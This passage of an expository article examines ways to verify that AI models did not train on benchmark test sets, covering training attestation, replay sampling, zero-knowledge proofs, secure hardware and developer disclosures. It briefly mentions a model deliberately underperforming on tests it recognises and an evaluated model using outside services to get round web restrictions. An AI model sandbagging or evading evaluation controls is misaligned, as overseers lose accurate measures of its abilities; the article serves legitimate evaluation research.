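The attestor can quickly update this sum each time it moves one token along the text. To look up a test question, an auditor hashes every 32-token run in it and checks whether the hashes occur in the chain. A question of 100 tokens has 69 such runs, and changing one token in the middle would leave 37 intact. But an auditor can't look up a question shorter than 32 tokens without knowing the text around it.

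Liu and Sharma also run a public leaderboard, which stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a stored hash. For an exclusion claim, a false match is better than a missed one, because the developer only has to explain it.

**Weight summaries.** For each weight matrix, the attestor multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the results. Liu and Sharma call this a sketch. With *l* vectors, a change to a row of the matrix must alter at least *l* + 1 of its weights to leave the sketch the same. Anyone who has the released model can compute its sketch and look for it in the chain. A match shows which recorded run ended in these weights, which a published corpus does not show.

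### What outsiders can check

If a developer publishes both the training data and the weights, outsiders can use Liu and Sharma's method to certify the full list of training data and the absence of an evaluation set. If the developer publishes only the weights, outsiders can still certify that the evaluation set is absent, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its data or training method. If the model is available only through an API, outsiders can certify neither because they can't compute the sketch, but an auditor with confidential access to the weights could compute it for them.

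The option for open-weight models is especially interesting because most of their developers keep their data secret. But public hashes would carry the same copyright risk as an unrestricted search service, so a developer might prefer to give the chain only to an auditor who answers questions about benchmarks.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using two GPUs for the larger ones. With the system running, the 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long to train and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. In a short test, the training loss was identical with and without the attestor.

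They measured these costs over 100 million tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining was up to 59,000 times as long. The record grows with the length of the run, so at eight bytes per hash, 5.9 trillion tokens would produce about 47 terabytes of data hashes. A large developer could store that easily, and an auditor can verify the chain as it arrives without keeping all of it, but nobody has yet tried the method at that scale.

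### How many updates a test set needs

Replay is needed only if the developer hides data from the record. An accidental leak, like the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data, would be in the declared batches, so a lookup would find it even without replay. A lookup alone is very useful, because most known leaks look like accidents.

A dishonest developer could declare one batch and train on another. If the attestor replays each update with probability *p*, and *k* updates use undeclared data, all of them escape with probability

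(1 − *p*)^*k*.

At a replay rate of 1 percent, the probability that 300 such updates all go undetected is about 5 percent, but the probability that a single one does is 99 percent. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how many updates a developer needs to train on a test set.

In the mid-training stage that Banaei and colleagues reran, each update covered about 2 million tokens, roughly eight times the 260,000 or so tokens in the GSM8K test split. Fine-tuning uses smaller batches. With 64 examples per batch, one pass over the split's 1,319 problems takes 21 updates. The table shows the probability that the developer escapes detection in several cases, and the replay rate that would catch the developer 95 percent of the time.

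| How the model trains on the GSM8K test split | Updates | Escapes at 1% replay | Replay rate for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, in a large batch | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| One pass in batches of 64 | 21 | 81% | 13% |
| Three passes in batches of 64 | 63 | 53% | 5% |
| Ten passes in batches of 64 | 210 | 12% | 1.4% |
| One pass, one problem per update | 1,319 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

Training on the test set in one large batch might not raise the score much, although the exclusion claim would still be false. Three passes are more worrying, because in the fine-tuning experiment described at the beginning, three repetitions of six benchmarks went with an average score about 11 points higher. A developer who did this with GSM8K alone would go undetected about half the time.

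That may still be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it is very unlikely to be caught. For stronger protection, the attestor could replay more updates from late in training, when a few copies of a test set have the largest effect.

Liu and Sharma report that their system detects undeclared data with near certainty at a 1 percent replay rate, but in those tests they spread the data evenly over the run, as a web crawl would. This case corresponds to the last row of the table. Someone who wanted to avoid detection would put the test set into as few updates as possible.

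They also argue that a developer can't keep retraining until the random checks miss every undeclared update, because at a 1 percent replay rate this would take 100 full training runs on average. That figure is right only for about 458 undeclared updates, where the chance that the checks miss them all is 0.99⁴⁵⁸, or about 0.01. With 21 undeclared updates, the developer would need 1.2 attempts on average. The real protection against retries is their rule that the verifier registers every run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

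### What the paper's own bound guarantees

The formal guarantee in *Training Witnesses* is much weaker than 0.99^*k*. It limits the probability that *k* invalid updates escape to ε^*k*, where in the worst case

ε = 1 − *p* × *g*/*N*.

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *g* is the smallest number of weights that someone can alter without changing the sketch. The formula ignores the negligible chance that the cryptography fails. If *g* is 100 and the model has 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of detecting an invalid update is 0.01 × 100/2,000,000,000, or 5 in 10 billion. For 300 updates, it is still only about 1 in 7 million.

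The guarantee is this weak because it covers changes that leave both the sketch and the optimizer state untouched. In that case, the replay compares just one randomly chosen weight, which is almost certainly not among the 100 altered ones. Ordinary training on undeclared text is much easier to catch because, with a standard optimizer such as AdamW, it also changes the optimizer state. The replay compares that state in full, so the simple formula applies to this kind of cheating.

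Someone might be able to teach a model a test set through changes that the sketch misses. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model on chosen 64-token sequences while keeping its sketch the same. The sketch detected every attempt they report. This suggests that evading the sketch is difficult, at least for small models and the optimization method they used, but it doesn't prove that it's impossible.

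### What the auditor has to take on trust

The attestor runs on a machine that the developer controls. To protect it, Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling it so thoroughly that they assume nobody can extract its secret keys or alter it without breaking the chain. A developer who did either could sign any record. Some of the attestor's functions also share a Python process with the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their safeguards there as "best-effort".

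They did not commission a professional security audit, but they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to reverse-engineer the program and produce a valid but false record. It failed after eight hours. A company with months to work and a stronger model would be a much harder test. In principle, the attestor could instead run inside a system that cryptographically proves its own computations. This would remove the need for obfuscation but make the attestor slower.

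A developer could also write the test questions into the training code, where they would never appear in any batch. Liu and Sharma therefore measure the size of the compiled program and require it to stay under a limit. The limit has to be quite strict, because the GSM8K test split is only about a megabyte of text and would be smaller when compressed.

Outsiders can also do the replaying. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to its checkpoints before a random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay. The committee compares gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights, and allows for the differences that hardware causes between honest runs. Checking the fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model this way added 14.3 percent to the computation.

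OVIG doesn't require an obfuscated program on the developer's machine, but the auditor has to trust that most committee members are honest. The developer also has to show the committee its data, which many companies would refuse to do. And because the committee replays only some intervals and tolerates small differences, brief training on a test set could go undetected here too.

### Proving every update

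A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data used. Applied to training, it could cover every update instead of a random sample. The training procedure usually does not stay secret, however, because the proof has to refer to a public algorithm (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025).

The difficulty is the amount of computation these proofs require. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning, and according to Liu and Sharma it takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls parameter-efficient fine-tuning the natural starting point for such proofs. In this kind of training, the developer keeps the large base model fixed and trains only a small set of added weights, called the adapter.

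Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) built a system of this type in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. The developer commits to the starting model, the training settings and a hash tree of the data. For every update, the developer then proves that each example in the batch came from the tree and that the new adapter weights were calculated correctly. The system combines these proofs into one proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can verify in less than 0.2 seconds.

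In Akgül and colleagues' tests, each update took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice that size. One of their datasets has 200,000 examples. In batches of 64, that makes 3,125 updates, or about 15 hours of proving for the small adapter. The proof system can't handle ordinary floating-point numbers, so the training uses rounded ones, which made perplexity 2 to 3 percent worse. The researchers don't name the base model or its size, so it's hard to tell how these times would carry over to other models.

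The proof fails if even one batch is undeclared, which is a major advantage over a 1 percent replay rate. But it shows only that all the training examples came from the committed tree. The developer still has to show that the tree contains no test items, and this tree is unsuitable for that because it hashes each question together with its answer and details such as its source and licence. An auditor who has only the test question can't calculate which hash to look for. The developer would need a second, sorted tree of short passages, and a proof that both trees cover the same data.

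*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes a kind of proof that takes much less computation, in an amount that doesn't grow with the number of updates. It certifies that a model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs that an auditor chose. This doesn't help with an exclusion claim, because a contaminated model could pass such a test as easily as a clean one.

### A plan for the largest models

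Proving a full pretraining run is far beyond the existing systems. An earlier analysis, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimated that the proof would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training. They think an auditor could reduce that work dramatically by checking random parts of the calculation instead of all of it.

In their plan, the developer publishes a commitment to the data, the model design and the starting weights before training begins. During training, it also commits to intermediate results from every layer at every step. The auditor later picks a step and some numbers within it, and the developer proves that those numbers follow from the committed data and weights. If at least 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the error.

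That figure holds within a step the auditor has picked. But the auditor checks only a sample of steps, so the same arithmetic applies as for Training Witnesses, and a test set that fits into one update would probably go undetected.

Commitments alone wouldn't show that the declared run took place, because a developer could invent a consistent set of them for a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want auditors to install devices on the cables between computers. These would hash the traffic and provide a record the developer doesn't control.

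They estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the training cost of a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. The design has not been built, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list 13 open problems, including a proof of the step that calculates gradients, which they say nobody has demonstrated for even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof for the floating-point numbers that chips use, since *zkDL* and Verifiable Fine-Tuning both cover this step with rounded numbers.

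The plan also does not cover models that activate only some of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning, the stage in which Olmo 3 trained on the ZebraLogic puzzles.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose keeping a log of hashes that commits to everything entering or leaving a data centre. Such a log could support an exclusion claim without showing what a model trained on, because if a test set never entered the data centre, no model there can have trained on it. The log would have to start before any copy of the test set arrived, and an auditor would need to be able to search the content behind the hashes.

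### Attested hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program ran in that area. If the whole training program ran there and hashed every batch, the attestation would cover every update without any replay or computationally demanding proof.

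*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) suggests this for hospitals that want to train a shared model on their patients' records. The finished model could come with an attestation of who contributed data and how the training worked. The paper also warns that attackers have repeatedly found side channels, such as timing or memory access patterns, that leak information from protected areas, and that programs run much more slowly when they move a lot of data in and out. This slowdown matters for large training runs, which move a great deal of data.

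Akgül and colleagues tried a more limited version. They ran the program that selects the training batches in a protected area and left the heavy calculations outside. This slowed training by only 3 to 6 percent, but it doesn't show how much overhead attesting a whole pretraining run would add.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection. This is probably acceptable for a leaderboard. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to it mainly for international agreements, where governments may not want to rely on a few companies' chips. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years.

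The table compares the methods. "Every update" means that a single undeclared batch should make the check fail.

| Method | Extra cost | Largest demonstration | What the auditor must trust | Updates checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion parameters | An obfuscated program on the developer's machine | Random 1% |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 14% more computation | Fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model | A majority of the committee | Random intervals |
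| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | 17 to 31 seconds per update | Adapters for an unnamed model | The cryptography | Every update |
| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 2 to 10%, estimated | None yet | The cryptography and the network devices | Sampled steps |
| Attested hardware | 3 to 6% for batch selection only | Batch selection in fine-tuning | The chip and its manufacturer | Every update, if all training runs inside |

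For a small model trained from scratch, Training Witnesses is the most practical of these methods today. For a fine-tuned adapter, a zero-knowledge proof is stronger, provided the developer can accept the proving time. None of the demonstrations approaches the scale of pretraining a frontier model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof that a model trained on exactly the committed data can't improve the rule for recognising copies. If the consortium behind Soofi S had used Training Witnesses, the chain would have recorded the paraphrased GPQA questions, but a lookup of the originals would probably have missed them, just as an n-gram search would. The auditor would still need access to the data, or a confidential search by meaning, to find them. A commitment would at least guarantee that the auditor was searching the data the model had trained on.

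The proofs also don't show what a starting model of unknown history was trained on. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, and Akgül and colleagues take a public starting model as given.

A developer who carried out every training stage can close this gap by recording them all and showing that the first stage started from random weights and each later stage started from the weights the previous one produced. For averaged models such as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the developer would also have to prove the averaging, because the final weights would not match the end of any single chain.

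## Which evidence suits which situation

Few developers keep a training log that outsiders can verify, so checking whether a model trained on an evaluation set usually requires other evidence. The table shows which claims each method can support and under which conditions.

| Method | What it can support | What it needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | Exposure or exclusion of an item or split | The data from every stage, or an auditor who has it | The record has gaps, or the copies are reworded |
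| Verified log, such as Training Witnesses | The same, even if the developer might lie | Logging from the first update | Only a few updates used hidden data |
| Test of item order | Exposure of a whole file | Token probabilities, and a file in random order | The order was not random, or training shuffled the items |
| Planted mark or withheld twin | Exposure of a split | A creator who prepared it before release | Someone removed the mark |
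| LLM Dataset Inference | Exposure of a split | Token probabilities, about 1,000 texts, and unseen texts from the same distribution | The two sets differ in style or difficulty |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Exposure of a large corpus | Token probabilities and far more than 2,000 texts | The synthetic text is easy to recognise |
| CoDeC | Which of several similar models is most familiar with a kind of text | Token probabilities | Someone treats the score as a verdict on one split |
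| Recitation | Exposure of an item or its source | Text answers | The passage is easy to guess |
| Second version of the test | An inflated score | Text answers, and other models' scores on both versions | The versions differ in format or difficulty |
| Questions written after training | Exclusion of those questions | A reliable date for the weights | The model looks up the answer, or the question existed earlier in another form |
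| Questions in custody | Exclusion of those questions | A record of everyone who had access | The developer receives the questions during an earlier test |

### How much certainty a decision requires

Suppose a company is choosing between two models that score 70 and 60 percent on GSM8K and suspects that the first trained on the test. If both would score 60 percent without contamination, the first must have memorised about a quarter of the problems, because it would have solved 60 percent of those anyway (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1). A statistical test with an efficacy of 0.3 has 80 percent power to detect exposure of 23 percent of the 1,319 problems, provided the auditor knows the clean average. A negative result would therefore help this company, even though it can't support an exclusion claim. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the same test would reliably detect exposure only if the model had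 trained on at least 59 percent of them. For that benchmark, the company should ask for records or write its own questions.

A public accusation requires strong evidence, such as detection of a planted mark with a known false positive rate. Leaderboard operators can act on weaker evidence, since they can stop displaying a score without accusing anyone.

Contamination matters less when a low score is the reassuring result. If a model fails a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon, the failure is still informative, because exposure to the questions would normally have raised its score. The exception is a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

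The choice of evidence also depends on the developer's motives. An ordinary search by an honest developer would find many accidental leaks. But if a large contract depends on the score, the developer has a reason to search carelessly or leave out an awkward dataset. The buyer should then want an outside auditor, or a commitment to the training data that the developer published before anyone questioned the score.

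### A fully open model and a public test

When a model's training data is published, as with Olmo 3, an auditor checking for the GSM8K test split should search that data. The auditor should start with the post-training data, because copies of test items seen late in training affect scores most and this data is small enough to search by meaning. An n-gram search can then cover the pretraining data.

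The auditor should report one score for all the problems and another for those without a match. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes this as part of an "audit trail" that every leaderboard should publish with its scores. The gap between the two scores isn't a measure of inflation, because widely circulated problems may also be easier. Running a known-clean model on the same two groups would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

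Statistical detectors add little here, though recitation can still reveal a gap in the search or the record.

### An open-weight model with undisclosed data

Google publishes the weights of Gemma 4, so outsiders can run every test that needs token probabilities. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, the model's technical report gives no details of how Google removed benchmark data. If the evaluation set is old and unmarked, a negative test result will usually be weak evidence that the model did not train on it.

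Evaluators don't need training records if they write new questions after the model's weights are final. Every text in *D* is then older than every item in *T*, so nothing in *D* can derive from *T*. This covers all training stages, undisclosed datasets and text from teacher models. It doesn't rule out duplicates by content, because someone may have written a very similar problem years earlier.

Open weights suit this argument well because anyone can record the hash of the weights file on the day of release and later show that they tested the same file. They can also run the model offline, so that it can't look up answers and the developer never sees the questions.

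The relevant date is when all training ended, which is often much later than the advertised cutoff. Kili Technology argues that contamination can't explain Gemma 4's improvement on the 2026 AIME because the exam took place after the model's pretraining cutoff of January 2025. But the problems could have entered during post-training if Google continued it after the exam.

### A model built on someone else's weights

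The coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2.5 on the open weights of Kimi 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor continued pretraining on a large dataset of code and then used reinforcement learning, but did not disclose the additional data. A claim that Composer 2.5 did not train on an evaluation set must therefore cover both Kimi's training and Cursor's.

Cursor could support its part of the claim by searching its records. For tests written after Kimi 2.5's release, that would be enough, because the base model can't have trained on them. For older tests, Cursor would also need evidence from Kimi's developer. Without it, Cursor could only answer "unknown".

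The public base model also makes exposure during fine-tuning easier to detect. Anyone who has the fine-tuned weights can compare the two models' losses on the test items, much as Banaei and colleagues did with a checkpoint from before mid-training. But Cursor's users don't have the weights of Composer 2.5, so Cursor or an auditor would have to make the comparison.

Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning is less useful. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a benchmark's train split improved lightly contaminated models and made heavily contaminated ones worse. So neither a rise nor a drop in score after fine-tuning is evidence that the base model was clean.

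### A closed model reached only through an interface

Someone who can see only a model's text answers can check whether it recites test material or compare its scores on two versions of a test. Neither method can establish that the model did not train on the test. Using questions written after the model was trained can, but every step of the argument from timing is weaker for a closed model than for a downloaded one.

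The developer may not know, or may not state, when its training data ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and one of its tests used 49 mathematics problems based on research abstracts posted that month. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33 percent without tools, but Anthropic warns that the training data may have included some of the abstracts and adds, "We have not verified this". Anthropic has access to its training data, so searching it for so few abstracts should have been quick.

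Very new tests can also be small, which makes their scores less precise. The ArXivMath result is based on 49 problems, so a score of 91 percent has a standard error of up to 4 points, close to the 4.6-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can also update a model without changing its name, so questions written after the original release may be older than the current weights. A dated snapshot helps if users trust the date. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a stronger solution, in which secure hardware runs the benchmark and the results go into a public registry. Users could then verify that they are using the model that the auditor tested.

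**Looking up answers.** A model with web access can look up answers to questions it never trained on. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also limited which web addresses the model could open, after discovering that a model could use outside services to get around the restrictions. Another Claude model reviewed the transcripts, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if the model was confirmed to have retrieved it from a source about the exam. The answer may even be inside the test environment, for example in a code repository's version history. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that a benchmark's creator can't certify in advance that a run will be free of looked-up answers, and that evaluators have to check each run.

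A new question can still test old material. For example, the theorem in a June abstract may have appeared earlier in a lecture or thesis. DeepSWE reduces this risk because its creators wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch instead of adapting existing code changes. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100 percent on a security benchmark but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The lower score would be expected if the model had remembered the old vulnerabilities, though the new tasks may simply have been harder.

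Finally, the developer may have had access to the questions. Vellum, a software company, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the model on those problems, but keeping them secret from the public can't rule it out. If the problems were divided at random, comparing the model's scores on that part and the rest would be an excellent test.

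### Keeping a test in custody

A question that has never left its creator's control can't be in anyone's training data, whether the creator wrote it before or after the model was trained. But testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer, so a test that was clean for one model can be contaminated for its successor. Developers may promise not to keep the prompts, but outsiders can see little of what happens to user data. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google scored zero for disclosing the main sources of the usage data it trains on.

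Google has tried a technical solution to this problem, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google loaded a Gemini model into a protected area of a cloud computer, where the evaluators also loaded their questions. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The research institute AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute in 2024 had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, so the Google pilot was the first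 in which both sides had real secrets to protect.

This arrangement protects questions only after they enter the protected area, so the evaluator needs a record of who saw them before then. The evaluators also had to trust Google's cloud, even though Google was the company being tested. A different cloud provider would make the result more convincing to a sceptic.

Even perfect custody prevents only what Angulo and colleagues call direct contamination. In their example, a private genomics benchmark has secret questions, but the model may have trained on the published case reports behind them. A model may also have learned the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or trained on so many problems with the same template that it no longer needs the intended reasoning. Evaluators can check for this last problem by changing names and numbers without changing the task, then reporting the scores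 on both versions.

### How closed developers report contamination

Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes the training data in general terms, as a deduplicated and filtered mix of public, private and synthetic material. The useful information is in the notes on individual tests, such as the warning about the June abstracts. Earlier that year, the company tried to measure memorisation directly. A digest of its Mythos Preview system card on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website reports that a Claude model compared each proposed bug fix with the reference solution and rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was to be memorised. Such ratings can identify suspicious answers, but a short bug may have only one sensible fix, so a model could match the reference without having memorised it.

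Ganhotra points out that both leading American developers have published scores with warnings. OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic noted with Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems. Such notes are of some use, but readers also need to know how many tasks the screens flagged and what the model scored on the rest.

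Internal benchmarks are even harder to assess. Fortune (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of items in its hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. Knowing that an evaluation was constructed after training is more useful to a reader than a general assurance that the company removed test data.

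Angulo and colleagues examined 41 documents, about half from AI developers and other organisations and the rest evaluation papers. None addressed all five of the researchers' types of contamination. The study's two outside coders often disagreed (median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so it would be unwise to rely on the study's exact figures for how often developers disclose each item.

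An uncontaminated test can still be flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

The audit also contains a hint of contamination that OpenAI doesn't discuss. Its human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the tasks to be broken. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, the main problem was that the tests were too lenient, which makes a task easier. That leaves 24.7 percent with problems that should usually make a good solution fail, such as a test for a detail that the description never mentions. A model that failed all of these could score at most 75.3 percent, yet the best model scored 80.3, so it must have passed some of them. It may have remembered the expected details or guessed them, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

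### What Cursor found in its own training data

In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a model they trained together. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. It said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, its internal coding benchmark, and that "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the CursorBench result out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

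Outsiders had not shown this and would have found it very hard to show. Epoch AI explains that Cursor takes the benchmark's tasks from real sessions in its code editor. The public has neither the tasks nor the codebase, so nobody outside the company could have recognised a file from the snapshot even if Grok 4.5 had recited it. Cursor could discover the problem because it knew what was in both the training data and the benchmark.

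Whether the snapshot contradicts an exclusion claim depends on the matching rule. Anthropic's system card says the CursorBench tasks come partly from Cursor's internal use, which probably includes work on Cursor's own code. If so, the snapshot is source material for some tasks, much as the Django repository is for SWE-bench. It might contain finished solutions, or it might only have made the model familiar with the code.

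Cursor could estimate the effect of training on the snapshot without retraining Grok 4.5. It could calculate how much better the model does on tasks from Cursor's codebase than on other tasks, then subtract the same difference for models that didn't train on the snapshot. A large remainder would suggest that the snapshot helped.

The training data may overlap with the benchmark beyond the snapshot. It also included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which cover users' interactions with codebases and tools, and the benchmark consists of tasks from users' sessions. Cursor doesn't mention whether it excluded the sessions behind CursorBench from this data. A company in this position should set aside the test sessions before it assembles a training set.

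Cursor has since replaced the tasks. The CursorBench 4.0 leaderboard lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 27.7 percent and ranked 73rd of 81 entries, so the company has evidently not arranged the benchmark to favor its own model. Cursor's disclosure about Grok 4.5 is also credible because it was embarrassing. The lack of similar footnotes from other developers is much weaker evidence, since they may have found nothing, not looked, or chosen not to disclose what they found.

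### How the methods check each other

Researchers need reliable training records to measure a detector's error rates, as Zarzecki and colleagues did with Pythia and OLMo 2. A detector can also expose a false record, but only if its false positive rate is low enough. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure that a record correctly shows no copies of a split, and LLM Dataset Inference then reports exposure. In Zarzecki and colleagues' comparison, the method detected 48 percent of known exposures and gave a false positive in 15 percent of the other cases. At those rates, the chance that the record is wrong rises from 5 percent to just under 15 percent. That is a reason to check the record again, but probably not to stop believing it.

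Now suppose the split contained DyePack's marked questions and the model matched seven of the eight planted patterns. A clean model would do this about once in 1.4 million tries. Even if the test detected only half of all exposures, the chance that the record is wrong would be above 99.99 percent. A mistake by the auditor would be more likely than a chance match, so the auditor would next check whether the marks had leaked in some other way.

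Methods that take less effort can also show where a search of the training data is worthwhile. If a model does much better on an old test than on new questions of the same kind, its developer should search the training data for the old test. The model may have trained on the old test, or the old test may be easier, and the search can distinguish these explanations when the two scores alone can't.

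### The case against insisting on provenance

Requiring training records could penalize developers who are open about their data. The leaks in Olmo 3 and Soofi S became public because their developers had published the training data. A leaderboard that warns only about known contamination could flag these models but not a closed competitor, which would reward secrecy. Leaderboards can address this by also showing a warning when contamination is unknown, and by letting open developers keep their scores on the items that had no match in the training data. A model with 12 known leaks among 1,319 questions should then look better than one whose developer has disclosed nothing.

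Cost is a weaker objection for large companies, because they need to organise their training data anyway and an exact search takes little computation. But a small team that fine-tunes someone else's model can't buy the original developer's records. A strict rule requiring those records would exclude such teams from leaderboards, so testing their models on new questions would be fairer.

New questions make provenance evidence unnecessary for many purposes, but good questions are expensive to write, and the newest sets are often small. Scores on changing tests are also hard to compare over time. For example, someone who wants to know how much models have improved on GSM8K since 2021 needs evidence about whether those models trained on GSM8K.

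Developers most often refuse access for reasons of confidentiality. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes hardware that releases only approved measurements, so that evaluators can examine a model's internal workings without exposing the developer's trade secrets. An auditor could use a similar arrangement for training data. The developer would load its corpus into a protected area, and the auditor would load the test questions and a search program. Only the list of matching questions would come out, so the developer would reveal no documents and the auditor could keep the test secret.

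Moving a whole pretraining corpus through protected hardware would be a much larger job than the Google pilot, which only ran a small model on a set of prompts. Auditors may struggle to pay for this work, since *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that outside evaluators often have very limited resources. Starting with the much smaller post-training data would be sensible. The auditor would still need a commitment made before the training run to know that the developer had loaded all of the data.
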